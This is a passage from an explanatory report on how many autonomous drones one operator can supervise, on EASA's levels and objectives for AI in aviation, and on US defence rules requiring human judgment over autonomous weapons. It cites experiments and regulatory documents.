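With five aircraft, the operator is busy for 150 seconds out of every 150. The formula assumes that requests arrive one after another, that the operator is never idle while an aircraft needs help, and that the operator always turns to the right aircraft. Nehme and Cummings write that these assumptions cannot hold, and they add wait time, during which an aircraft needs attention but does not get it. An aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another, is still reorienting after switching from another, or has not noticed the problem. Wait time goes into the denominator because it lengthens each episode in which an aircraft needs help. With 30 seconds of waiting, the estimate becomes:

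120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3 aircraft

This correction is rough, because an operator who keeps one aircraft waiting is often working on another. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, offer the corrected formula as an upper limit, not an exact prediction. They also cite studies in which performance became much worse once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Seventy per cent of the 150-second cycle is 105 seconds, enough for three 30-second interactions but not four, so this limit also gives three aircraft.

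Neglect time depends on the person as well as the machine. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator thinks it can. Suppose the aircraft in the example can manage for 120 seconds, but a cautious operator checks each one after 60. The simple formula then gives three aircraft instead of five. A trusting operator who waits 180 seconds will leave each aircraft in trouble for a minute. In the study's experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

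### Why simultaneous emergencies break the estimate

Averages hide the moments when several aircraft need help together. If all five aircraft in the example have a problem at the same time and each takes 30 seconds to fix, the waits before the operator starts on them are:

0, 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds

If an aircraft can survive only 45 seconds without help, the operator reaches two in time and loses the other three. If an emergency needs continuous attention, neglect time is zero and the formula gives a fan-out of one.

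Treating emergencies as independent also underestimates how often several aircraft will need help at once. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing urgent help in any five-minute period. If the emergencies are independent, two or more drones will need help in about one period in 5,300. If every emergency instead comes from a shared cause, such as a storm or a satellite navigation failure, each drone's risk is the same, but all 20 will need help together in one period in 1,000. These figures are invented, but real fleets do share weather, software, navigation signals and radio links. The number of aircraft one person can safely supervise therefore depends on what the aircraft can do on their own when the supervisor can't respond.

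### Four simulated drones and twelve operators

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits with 12 people, nine of whom had some piloting experience. (Cummings is the engineer who argues for certifying weapons instead of keeping them under human control.) After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew their planned routes autonomously, and the participants changed the plans when threats or targets moved. Each participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

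Three participants used each of four displays. The first display listed the schedule in a table, and the second drew it as a timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods and recommended changes. The fourth armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator objected.

| What the drone was waiting for | Average wait |
|---|---|
| The operator to solve its problem | 81.5 seconds |
| The operator to finish with another drone | 35.0 seconds |
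| The operator to notice that it needed help | 263.7 seconds |

Failure to notice accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Operators forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area. Adding the measured waits to the fan-out formula reduced predicted capacity in the harder session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display.

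Users of the display with recommendations spent so much time perfecting the future schedule that they missed current problems, and long queues formed late in the harder session. This was unexpected, because the recommendations should have saved attention.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because only three people used each display and the scenarios ran several times faster than real time. Operators' slowness to notice a drone in trouble is harder to dismiss, since it was the largest source of delay in both sessions. This suggests that designers can save more time by making a drone in trouble obvious than by shortening the commands that fix the problem.

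Vibrating alerts might help one operator supervise several aircraft. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people who monitored autonomous aircraft reported lower awareness and a higher workload than people who monitored ground vehicles. Touch cues, alone or combined with visual ones, improved awareness compared with visual cues alone, without adding to workload. However, participants rated their own awareness and workload, and a person can feel well informed while missing a hazard.

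### Calling a play

In a delegation interface, the operator chooses a named task with limits, and software works out the steps. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who developed the idea, compared it to a sports team's playbook. The coach calls a play that everyone has practised, and the players adapt it to what happens on the field.

An F-22 pilot who steers a drone has to give it headings and altitudes and correct them as the situation changes. With a play, the pilot might call "patrol" and fill in a few limits:

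- stay inside a marked area between 20,000 and 30,000 feet;
- report any aircraft that enters, but do not fire;
- leave after 40 minutes, or earlier if fuel reaches the reserve.

The drone then chooses its own turns, speeds and search pattern. The pilot has still set the goal and the boundaries, as tracking requires, and can check in advance whether the boundaries are right. A play is a form of what Schraagen calls "bounded autonomy".

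Plays improve both terms of the fan-out formula. If calling a play takes 20 seconds and the drone can then work alone for ten minutes, the estimate is 600 ÷ 20 + 1 = 31 aircraft, but no fighter pilot could direct that many through an air battle. The formula is of little use once routine work is so easy that capacity depends almost entirely on rare events.

A pilot may also misunderstand a play without realizing it. For example, the pilot may think "patrol" allows the drone to follow an intruder across the boundary, while the software makes it turn back. To prevent this, the display should show the active play, its limits and what will end it, and the drone should report when it cannot carry out the play as ordered.

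Plain-language commands make such misunderstandings more likely. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system, built on machine-learning models, in which an operator types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire. The system divides the work among up to five drones and returns the locations of any incidents with supporting camera images. This is far quicker than planning five routes. But a request to check houses for fire doesn't specify a minimum height, no-fly areas or what to do if a drone fails, so somebody must have set these beforehand. The developers tested the system without human participants, so it is unknown whether operators would notice if it misinterpreted a request.

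### Thirty seconds to object

Management by exception reduces the operator's work further. The software notifies the operator of its next action and carries it out unless the operator objects in time. In the fourth display that Cummings and Mitchell tested, a coloured box appeared 30 seconds before a drone armed or fired a weapon. If the operator did nothing and the programmed rules of engagement allowed the action, the drone carried it out.

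People who used this display still failed to notice problems, and the waits reduced their predicted capacity by 36 per cent, the smallest loss among the four displays. The display did well at keeping four drones working, but using it to control weapons carries the same danger as Patriot's automatic mode, because the system acts unless the operator objects.

The danger grows with the number of aircraft. If checking one target takes 15 seconds and four drones ask at the same moment, the operator can check two before all four deadlines pass. The other two fire unchecked. Requiring consent for each shot reverses the default, so the unchecked drones hold fire and may miss their targets. Which default is better depends on which mistake is worse. For a delivery drone that wants to fly around a rain shower, silence can safely count as agreement. For a missile, it should not, except perhaps against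 an attack too fast for anyone to answer. (Whether a force may field such a weapon at all is a matter for its rules on autonomous weapons.)

### When the link fails

Every form of supervision described so far depends on a radio link. If the link fails, the operator can no longer see the aircraft's state, change its orders or stop it, so the designer has to decide in advance what the aircraft will do.

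Civil drones usually follow a fixed plan when they lose their control link. A small drone typically waits briefly for the signal to come back, then flies home or lands at a chosen place. A larger one follows a route agreed beforehand, and in the United States its transponder can send the code 7400 to alert controllers that the link is lost. The main advantage of a fixed plan is predictability, because controllers can move other traffic out of the way even when they can't speak to anyone who controls the drone. But if a network failure sends 20 drones home together, they may all arrive over the same landing pads with little battery left, so each needs a place to wait or an alternative site.

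If every CCA flew home when it lost contact, an enemy could remove the whole force from a battle by jamming its radios, and a predictable route home would make the aircraft easier to ambush. The US defence research agency DARPA has therefore tested a different approach in its CODE programme. *GURU* reports that one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, and that some trials took place with communications offline and GPS unavailable. The aircraft had to coordinate among themselves and continue the mission.

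Continuing is riskier when the aircraft is armed, because the commander's reasons can change while the link is down, and the software would go on tracking the old ones. A ceasefire may begin, or a friendly aircraft may enter the area. A friendly aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 80 nautical miles in ten minutes, so an area that was clear when the link failed may not stay clear for long.

The Air Force has not published how CCAs behave in this situation. One defensible design would lock the drone's weapons as soon as contact is lost, but let it continue its patrol for a set number of minutes while avoiding threats, then leave by one of several routes. This would give up some military advantage because jamming would still disarm the drone, but it could keep searching and return with what it had recorded. A commander who wanted the drone to keep firing would need to authorize that before launch,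 specify the targets and duration, and be accountable for the choice.

### Sharing a fleet

If one person cannot cope with every emergency, several people can share supervision of the aircraft. Engineers call this m:N operation, in which m people supervise N aircraft. NASA sponsors a working group on it with members from government, industry and universities. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026), the group's central question is how few people can safely oversee a growing number of aircraft without having too much or too little to do.

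One subgroup is developing simulations to work out how often people must intervene, so that a company could test its staffing before applying to the FAA. Others study how crew members should divide tasks and hand aircraft to one another, how to measure workload and safety, and where the rules for small drones have gaps. The US Army has told the group about the difficulty of managing several systems under jamming. The group produces research and advice for future standards, but it cannot approve a ratio of aircraft to operators.

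Sharing aircraft among a team of operators works only if the team has spare capacity. Suppose four people each supervise five drones, the most each can handle. If one drone has an emergency that needs one person's full attention, the other three must divide the remaining 19, more than six each. A fifth person would keep everyone within the limit. But handovers also take time, because the person taking over must learn where each drone is and what it is doing, and they happen when the team is busiest. Practised handovers and a display that shows who is responsible for each aircraft therefore matter as much as the number of staff.

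| Question | CCA directed by a fighter pilot | Civil fleet with remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| What may the function do? | Turn directives into manoeuvres and combat tasks | Fly planned routes and carry out lost-link plans |
| Who can stop it? | The pilot, while the link works | The remote staff, while the link works |
| How long do they have? | Unpublished; possibly seconds in combat | Minutes for a change of route, seconds for a nearby aircraft |
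| What can they see? | An interface on the fighter, beside its own displays | The state of the whole fleet, with less attention for each drone |
| Who answers for the result? | The pilot for the directives; the Air Force and developers for how the software carries them out | The remote pilot in command; the company for the number of drones assigned |

The last row is easy to get wrong after an accident. If a company assigns 20 drones to someone who can supervise five and two of them fail together, the log will record that this person did not respond to one of them in time, which will look like inattention. Under the ordering of responsibility, authority and ability, that person cannot fairly be held responsible for a drone they had no time to attend to, and most of the responsibility lies with the manager who chose the ratio. An investigator can trace the decision to that manager only if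 the company has recorded who approved 20 drones per person and what evidence they had.

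## European civil aviation guidance on AI and human oversight

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, classifies AI systems into seven levels according to how a person and the system divide decisions and actions. The levels help determine what a developer must show before EASA approves a system. One of EASA's examples of Level 3A, the second highest, is a person who supervises a fleet of drones and intervenes only after an alert. The levels apply only to AI techniques, chiefly machine learning. The 737 MAX stabiliser function, Auto GCAS and Garmin Autoland have no level, however much authority they have, because they run on conventional software.

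### Guidance first, rules later

EASA explores future rules in concept papers and then drafts them as notices of proposed amendment (NPAs). By September 2026 it had reached this point:

| Document | Date | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published guidance | Levels 1 and 2, machine learning only |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Comments closed in March 2026, EASA's responses pending | General specifications for AI that assists people or works with them |
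| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026, still a proposal | Adds Level 3 and further AI techniques |
| Second NPA | Planned for 2026 | Still to come | Will apply the general specifications to individual fields of aviation |

Bailey reported the plan for two proposals in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described their status during EASA's annual AI conference in September 2026. According to EASA (2026), Issue 03 also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. No proposed rule covers Level 3 yet.

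None of these documents is binding law, but EASA wrote in its AI roadmap that it was already applying its first concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Special conditions are requirements for a single project whose technology the existing rules do not cover, so a manufacturer may have to meet objectives that are not in any regulation.

### One diversion function at seven levels

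For example, if a passenger on an airliner falls ill and the crew has to choose an airport, a machine-learning model trained on weather records and past flights could have a different role at each level. Level 0 does not appear in Issue 02, but EASA (2026) included it in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

| Level | What the software does | The pilot's authority |
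|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sorts weather reports in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not affected |
| 1A, augmentation | Predicts the crosswind at each airport and displays it | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Ranks three airports; the pilot picks one and sets up the diversion | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Sets up and flies the diversion under the pilot's direction | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Argues for a different airport, makes some decisions itself and exchanges tasks with the pilot during the flight | Partial |
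| 3A, safeguarded automation | Chooses the airport and flies there; a person can step in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Does the same with nobody overseeing it | None |

In this table, authority has EASA's narrow meaning, the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

EASA built the scheme on the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, but the scheme gives each system a single level, the highest that any of its AI functions reaches. That level stays the same throughout a flight. If the diversion software mostly predicts crosswinds but can also fly the route, it is a Level 2A system even while the pilot is using only the predictions. An applicant who is unsure must assume the higher level. EASA also warns against splitting a system into very small functions, because some will be tasks no pilot was meant to supervise, and these would make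 the level too high.

### Where Level 2 ends

At Level 1, the end user (the person operating the system) makes and carries out every decision. At Level 2, the software can select and carry out actions, but the end user keeps "full oversight and override capability" at all times. At Level 3, the software has "full authority to make and implement decisions". A person monitors it remotely at Level 3A, and there is no end user at Level 3B.

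The sublevels divide authority more finely. At Level 2A, a pilot can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At 2B, the pilot can still intervene in every action, but the software makes some decisions with relative independence. At 3A, the person can override only selected decisions, and only when safety or security requires it.

These definitions do not specify how much time an override needs. In the hypothetical engine-fire case, the pilot had a cancel button but only three seconds to make a judgment that takes seven. If that function used machine learning, its manufacturer might classify it as Level 2 because the button exists. But EASA defines supervision as a *capability* to intervene, which this pilot lacks, so Level 3 would be more accurate.

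Objective HF-04 partly addresses the problem. When procedures call for a second person to check a decision, the software must request that check from the end user and allow "timely intervention". EASA sets no minimum time, so each applicant must propose and justify one. In its conference paper, EASA acknowledged that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

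### What the pilot needs to know, and when

Higher levels require more human-factors work. At Level 1A, developers can follow existing rules for cockpit displays. From Level 1B, they must also give the end user useful information about how the software reached its result, which EASA calls operational explainability.

The most useful test is in Objective EXP-12, which treats an explanation as relevant if the person can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. For the diversion, "Nantes, 91 per cent" would fail this test. "Nantes is the shortest flight and the crosswind is within limits, but hospital facilities have not been checked" would show the pilot the reasons for the choice and what the software had not checked. EASA suggests that an explanation might also include the software's goal, its data sources, any trade-offs it made and the assumptions behind its training.

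A pilot in an emergency cannot read all of that. EXP-13 therefore requires developers to choose a level of detail, EXP-15 to decide when the explanation appears, and EXP-16 to provide more detail on request. If an action will affect the flight, the explanation should normally come before it. EASA's example is software that can lower the landing gear, which changes how the aircraft performs. When there is no time, the explanation can come afterwards, and the pilot must rely on their training on the software. EASA calls this "latent explainability", and the first 737 MAX crews had none for the stabiliser function.

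EASA notes that people who trust a system may accept a less detailed explanation, while those who distrust it may want more detail. If a developer followed this literally, the pilots most prone to automation bias would see the fewest reasons to doubt the software. It would be safer to vary the detail according to the time available and how serious a mistake would be.

EXP-17 requires the explanation to be valid. This is difficult with machine learning because a program can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with the model's output. EASA suggests ways of meeting most of the explanation objectives but offers none for this one.

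### A shared picture and divided tasks

At Level 2B, the software's representation of the situation needs to be compatible with the pilot's understanding of it. HF-01 requires the software to build its own representation of the aircraft, the surroundings and the end user's state. HF-02 requires it to improve the pilot's situational awareness, and HF-03 requires it to support situational awareness shared by both. EASA adds that this shared awareness should reflect the pilot's and that the software should change its representation when the pilot asks.

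That keeps the pilot in charge, but it could also copy the pilot's mistakes. In the A350 experiment, one pilot headed for Lisbon after overlooking that crosswinds had closed the airport. Software that adopted the pilot's understanding of the situation would have helped him fly there. A better design would keep both the pilot's belief and the weather report, and show that they conflict.

EASA describes how work is divided between the pilot and the software using an *allocation scheme* and an *allocation pattern*. The scheme is the fixed set of all tasks the software may perform, and the pattern is the set it is performing at a given moment. At Level 2A the designer defines the patterns in advance, while at Level 2B the pilot and the software can change them during the flight, as HF-09 requires. For example, the pilot might hand over the radio for the rest of the flight or ask the software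 to run one check.

Each task is assigned to either the pilot or the software, never to both at once. In one of EASA's examples, the software manages speed during a descent while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and does not interfere with the throttles. A specification would have to reconcile this division with the pilot's right to override the software at any time. It could state that the pilot takes back control of the throttles just by moving them, and that the display then shows that the pilot has control.

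### When the pilot or the software is wrong

European rules already require cockpit designers to prevent errors as far as possible and to help crews manage those that still happen. EASA acknowledges in Issue 02 that no equivalent human-factors requirement covers all of air traffic control, so designers of AI tools for controllers have fewer existing requirements to build on than designers of cockpit AI.

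Several of the new objectives would require the software to check for human error. Under HF-05, it must recognise a poor strategy in a complex situation, propose a better one, give reasons for it, and accept a refusal. HF-07 extends this to poor decisions under time pressure, which the software might detect from the phase of flight, the pace of the pilot's inputs or stress in the pilot's voice. In the Lisbon case, a warning about the crosswind limit would have been enough.

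EASA does not set a rate for false warnings, but that rate would matter greatly. Suppose a pilot makes 98 good decisions and two poor ones over a set of difficult flights. Software that flags both poor decisions and 10 per cent of the good ones will give about 12 warnings, ten of them false. A pilot who learns that five in six warnings are false may well dismiss the correct ones too.

Spoken instructions can cause errors of their own. If a pilot says "take the radio", meaning only the next call, the software may recognise every word and still take the radio for the rest of the flight. EASA calls this misinterpretation, and reserves "misunderstanding" for cases where the listener doesn't grasp the literal meaning. HF-10 requires the software to acknowledge the pilot's intention as it has interpreted it. HF-11 to HF-13 require the software to detect and resolve cases where the pilot misunderstands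 or misinterprets it.

HF-06 covers failures and other abnormal situations. The software should detect whether it has stopped functioning, is producing wrong output or is relying on bad information, then give the pilot the cause, a remedy and the consequences. If the diversion software loses its weather data, it might withdraw its ranking and warn that any later choice will need a manual weather check. Wrong output is the hardest of these conditions to detect because a model can assign high confidence to an incorrect result.

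For that reason developers also have to monitor the model's confidence and check that the model stays within its operational domain. EXP-18 requires training in how to respond to those monitors, and EXP-19 requires a warning early enough for the pilot to act. EASA concedes that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives.

### Assurance levels

The AI level describes how people and software share decisions. The assurance level sets how rigorous the development evidence must be, based on how severe a failure would be. A function with a lower AI level can need a higher assurance level. For example, a Level 1A display that shows the runway's position in fog leaves every decision to the pilot but could cause a crash if it is wrong, while a Level 2A function that adjusts the cabin lighting acts by itself but can do very little harm.

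In simplified form, EASA's initial policy for aircraft is:

| Worst effect of a failure | Assurance level | Machine learning EASA will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | None |
| Hazardous | B | None |
| Major | C | Models trained on labelled examples |
| Minor | D | Models trained on labelled or unlabelled data |

Similar limits apply to air traffic systems, which use a different scale. EASA says the exclusion is due to limited experience with its guidance and because there is no agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives.

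Engineers normally assure conventional software by tracing its behaviour to written requirements and following a disciplined process to find mistakes, rather than by estimating a failure rate. This process does not suit a trained model, because the model's behaviour comes largely from its data. EASA's replacement is *learning assurance*, which is evidence that developers found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs adequately on new data and under varying conditions. Developers must show that the data are correct, complete and representative of the conditions in which the model will work.

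Testing alone cannot fill the gap at the upper levels. Suppose a developer wants to show with about 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in ten million flight hours, a usual order of magnitude for hazardous failures. The number of hours it would have to run without a failure is about:

3 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 3,400 years. Simulation is much faster, but its results count only to the extent that the simulated conditions resemble real ones.

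Engineers can often give a component a lower assurance level if an independent component protects against its failure. EASA does not initially allow that reduction inside the part of a system that contains machine learning. Adding a simple, verified monitor like the one in Auto GCAS would therefore not be enough to lower a model from level B to level C.

The exclusion still depends on a correct hazard rating. Boeing's "major" rating for the 737 MAX stabiliser function rested partly on how quickly it expected pilots to respond. EASA's policy would allow a machine-learning function with the same rating, which would need level C evidence. Anyone relying on the policy to keep machine learning out of the most dangerous functions therefore has to test the assumptions about pilots first.

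EASA may relax its position. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the opening chapters of proposed Issue 03, describes a "net safety benefit" provision that would let an EASA board lower the required assurance level by one step if AI demonstrably makes an operation safer overall. The board could never do this for the most catastrophic failures. A reasonable argument for the provision is that people also die when a regulator refuses a system that would prevent many accidents. But the benefit can be hard to measure, as with the disputed count of Auto GCAS saves in the F-22.

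### Accountability at Level 3

EASA states in Issue 02 that accountability at Levels 1 and 2 remains as it is today, with the end user accountable for the operation. For Level 3, it says only that future guidance will have to consider how the transfer of authority affects accountability.

The difficulty begins earlier, at Level 2B, where the pilot has partial authority but remains accountable for the whole operation. This conflicts with the ordering of responsibility, authority and ability in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' work. EASA could answer that the pilot can still stop every action. That is a good answer when the pilot can see why an action is wrong, but a much weaker one when the software is following far more data than the pilot, which EASA presents as one of the software's advantages.

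At Level 3A, a remote supervisor has even less authority, and at Level 3B there is no end user to hold accountable. Accountability could then fall on the operator, the manufacturer or the people who approved the system. EASA had not settled this question by September 2026, when its list of questions for regulators to raise with applicants included who remains responsible under advanced automation.

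EXP-09 requires developers to record enough data to reconstruct the software's inputs, outputs and interactions with the end user, including moments when their cooperation deteriorated. On an aircraft, the recording must survive a crash. Investigators could use it to establish that the software chose Nantes and the supervisor did not object, but the backward link also requires a record of the design decisions.

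### Articles 14 and 108 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which excludes military systems, entered into force in August 2024. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

Article 108 of the EU AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Article 14 on human oversight. Developers of cockpit AI will therefore meet those requirements mainly through aviation rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* defines the rulemaking task and divides it into a general framework, guidance on complying with that framework, changes for the fields that Article 108 covers, and changes for other fields,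 such as aerodromes.

Human oversight is hardest to reconcile with Level 3. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes two forms of oversight in Issue 03 that are meant to satisfy Article 14. In *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In *delegated oversight*, an independent "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful human.

Remote oversight depends on an alert, so if the diversion software chooses a closed airport without detecting a problem, the supervisor has no reason to check the choice. Delegated oversight resembles run-time assurance, and an independent monitor may well react faster and more reliably than a bored supervisor. But Article 14 refers to oversight by "natural persons", which excludes a monitor. EASA might argue that people exercise oversight when they set the monitor's limits. That might satisfy the tracing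 condition, but it goes beyond the ordinary meaning of overseeing a system in use.

### Doubts among pilots and developers

In a survey published by EASA (2025), aviation professionals rated their acceptance of AI across eight hypothetical scenarios at an average of 4.4 out of 7. About two-thirds rejected at least one scenario. Their main concerns were AI's performance limits, data protection, accountability and safety. They also feared losing their skills, which any override at Level 2 depends on.

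Pilots' unions have objected most strongly to airliners with fewer pilots, and EASA's example of a Level 2B system is a "virtual co-pilot" for such an aircraft. Under the Level 2B objectives, this co-pilot must notice poor decisions, propose alternatives and argue for them. The single-pilot research that EASA commissioned found no substitute for such questioning. Until someone builds software that can reliably question a pilot's decisions, the unions have the stronger argument.

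EASA reports in Issue 02 that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants from machine learning back to knowledge-based AI, whose facts and rules people can inspect. Other developers limit the software's role. At the September 2026 conference, Kairós Aeroespacial presented a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options, and stressed that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", as AVweb reported. By that description, the assistant is probably a Level 1B system, which would not have to meet the harder objectives for Level 2.

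### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for bringing AI into existing certification processes step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. It does not rank systems by how much authority they have. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose model is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. EASA's Issue 02 covers only models that are frozen when EASA approves them, which are similar to the FAA's "learned" AI.

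The two agencies differ more in how they describe AI. The FAA warns against personifying it and wants people to treat it as a tool. EASA writes in Issue 02 that AI systems "will soon become teammates", although it prefers the term "situation representation" to "situation awareness" for software, to avoid personification. The FAA's language fits accountability better, because a human co-pilot can answer for a bad decision, but under EASA's Level 2 guidance the pilot remains accountable for one made by a virtual co-pilot.

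## Defence rules on human judgment over the use of force

The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, so its human oversight requirement does not apply to weapons. In the United States, the main rules on autonomy in weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They apply to conventional software as well as machine learning. The central rule is that a weapon's design must allow its commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

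The directive covers armed aircraft, with or without a crew, and guided munitions that can select targets. It excludes mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. An unarmed drone that finds a target and passes its position to a bomber is therefore excluded, even if the drone's software made the most important judgment.

### Is the 2023 text still in force?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. The firm thinks the memorandum could lead to a major change in autonomous weapons policy. Whether the department issued an update was unconfirmed as of late November 2026, so the 2023 text may no longer be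 in force.

The memorandum gives conflicting indications of what an update would contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to deployment, but also for military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. Taken literally, this definition would exclude a weapon that has lost its radio link.

A revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, moves towards more autonomy. It foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This standard is stricter than the 2023 directive, which allows weapons to select and strike targets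 autonomously if they meet its conditions.

### One radar, or any radar of its kind

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft carries a warhead and a receiver that recognises the signals of a certain type of air defence radar. (Israel has sold a munition that works in broadly this way, the Harpy, since the 1990s.) A commander could use the aircraft in two ways:

- From a satellite photograph, the commander picks a radar on a particular hill, and the aircraft flies there and attacks it.
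- The commander marks an area of 20 by 15 kilometres, and the aircraft searches it for up to 40 minutes and attacks any radar of that type.

Under the directive, a weapon is *semi-autonomous* if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It is *autonomous* if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention. The attack on the hill is semi-autonomous, even if the aircraft steers itself and times its own dive.

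The area search is autonomous. A "specific target group" has to be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and the definition expressly excludes a general class or a particular model. A commander who chooses a type of radar has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense. If the operator had an abort button, the aircraft would still be an autonomous weapon, but an "operator-supervised" one.

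The boundary is less sharp for missiles that find their target only after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. An aircraft sent to a one-kilometre circle around a known radar could qualify on this basis, while one sent to search 300 square kilometres could not. The directive does not specify how large the search area can be before a weapon no longer qualifies.

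### What "appropriate" leaves open

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 directive for keeping the ambiguous wording of the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association noted that the directive does not clarify "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US government defends this flexibility, arguing that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. This is reasonable, because a ship's gun firing at a missile seconds away cannot wait for approval, while staff may have a day to plan an air strike. But "appropriate" is no more testable than "meaningful", and two reviewers could apply it quite differently to the same aircraft.

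The more specific requirements are more useful to an engineer. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must give clear feedback on the system's status, and operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For the radar-hunting aircraft, a display might show "searching, will attack without approval, 22 minutes left". The directive sets no minimum time for an operator to stop an attack, so a design that allowed only three seconds for a veto could be accepted unless a tester or reviewer objected.

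Testing must include realistic countermeasures by an enemy who adapts. A radar crew, for example, might switch off its transmitter, move, or set up a decoy that copies the signal. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour. Before the weapon enters service, developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

Software updates need their own tests, including tests of any new operating state and of the transitions between states. The radar hunter might have four states: transit, search, attack and return. Suppose an update lets it switch from "return" to "attack" if it detects a radar on the way home. Each state may work as before, but the aircraft could now attack outside the area the commander marked. Under the directive, such a change may require repeating operational testing of the whole system.

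None of these tests has a numerical pass mark. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) said testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, whereas the 2023 text calls for "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war, but somebody still has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The 2023 text also explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission.

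Projects do not always follow written requirements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

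The survey suggests that monitoring after deployment, which Directive 3000.09 also requires, is a weak point. It does not show that any weapon breaches the directive, because the ten projects included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage.

### After the link fails

Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost communications was not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text does not state this rule. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, called the update "a clarification, not a major change". That is largely true for semi-autonomous weapons, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets when its link failed would have an autonomous mode and would no longer count as semi-autonomous.

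The closest rule in the 2023 text requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other constraints consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. The area limit is an improvement on the 2012 version, which mentioned only time.

If the radar hunter loses contact after ten minutes, it may therefore continue for the remaining 30, provided its commander intended that. It cannot request further input without a link, so it has to stop when it reaches the limit of its time or area. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must prepare for. It does not require weapons to lock when contact is lost, though locking would suit some armed drones, including Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

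### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. Two of the three are the same at both stages: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

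Before development, they check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review and plans for testing. Before fielding, they need evidence that the weapon, its interface and its training work under realistic conditions. If the air force later wanted the radar hunter to attack missile launchers as well, the new targets could require both reviews again.

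Four kinds of weapon do not need these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against equipment such as missiles, when an attack is very fast or very large;
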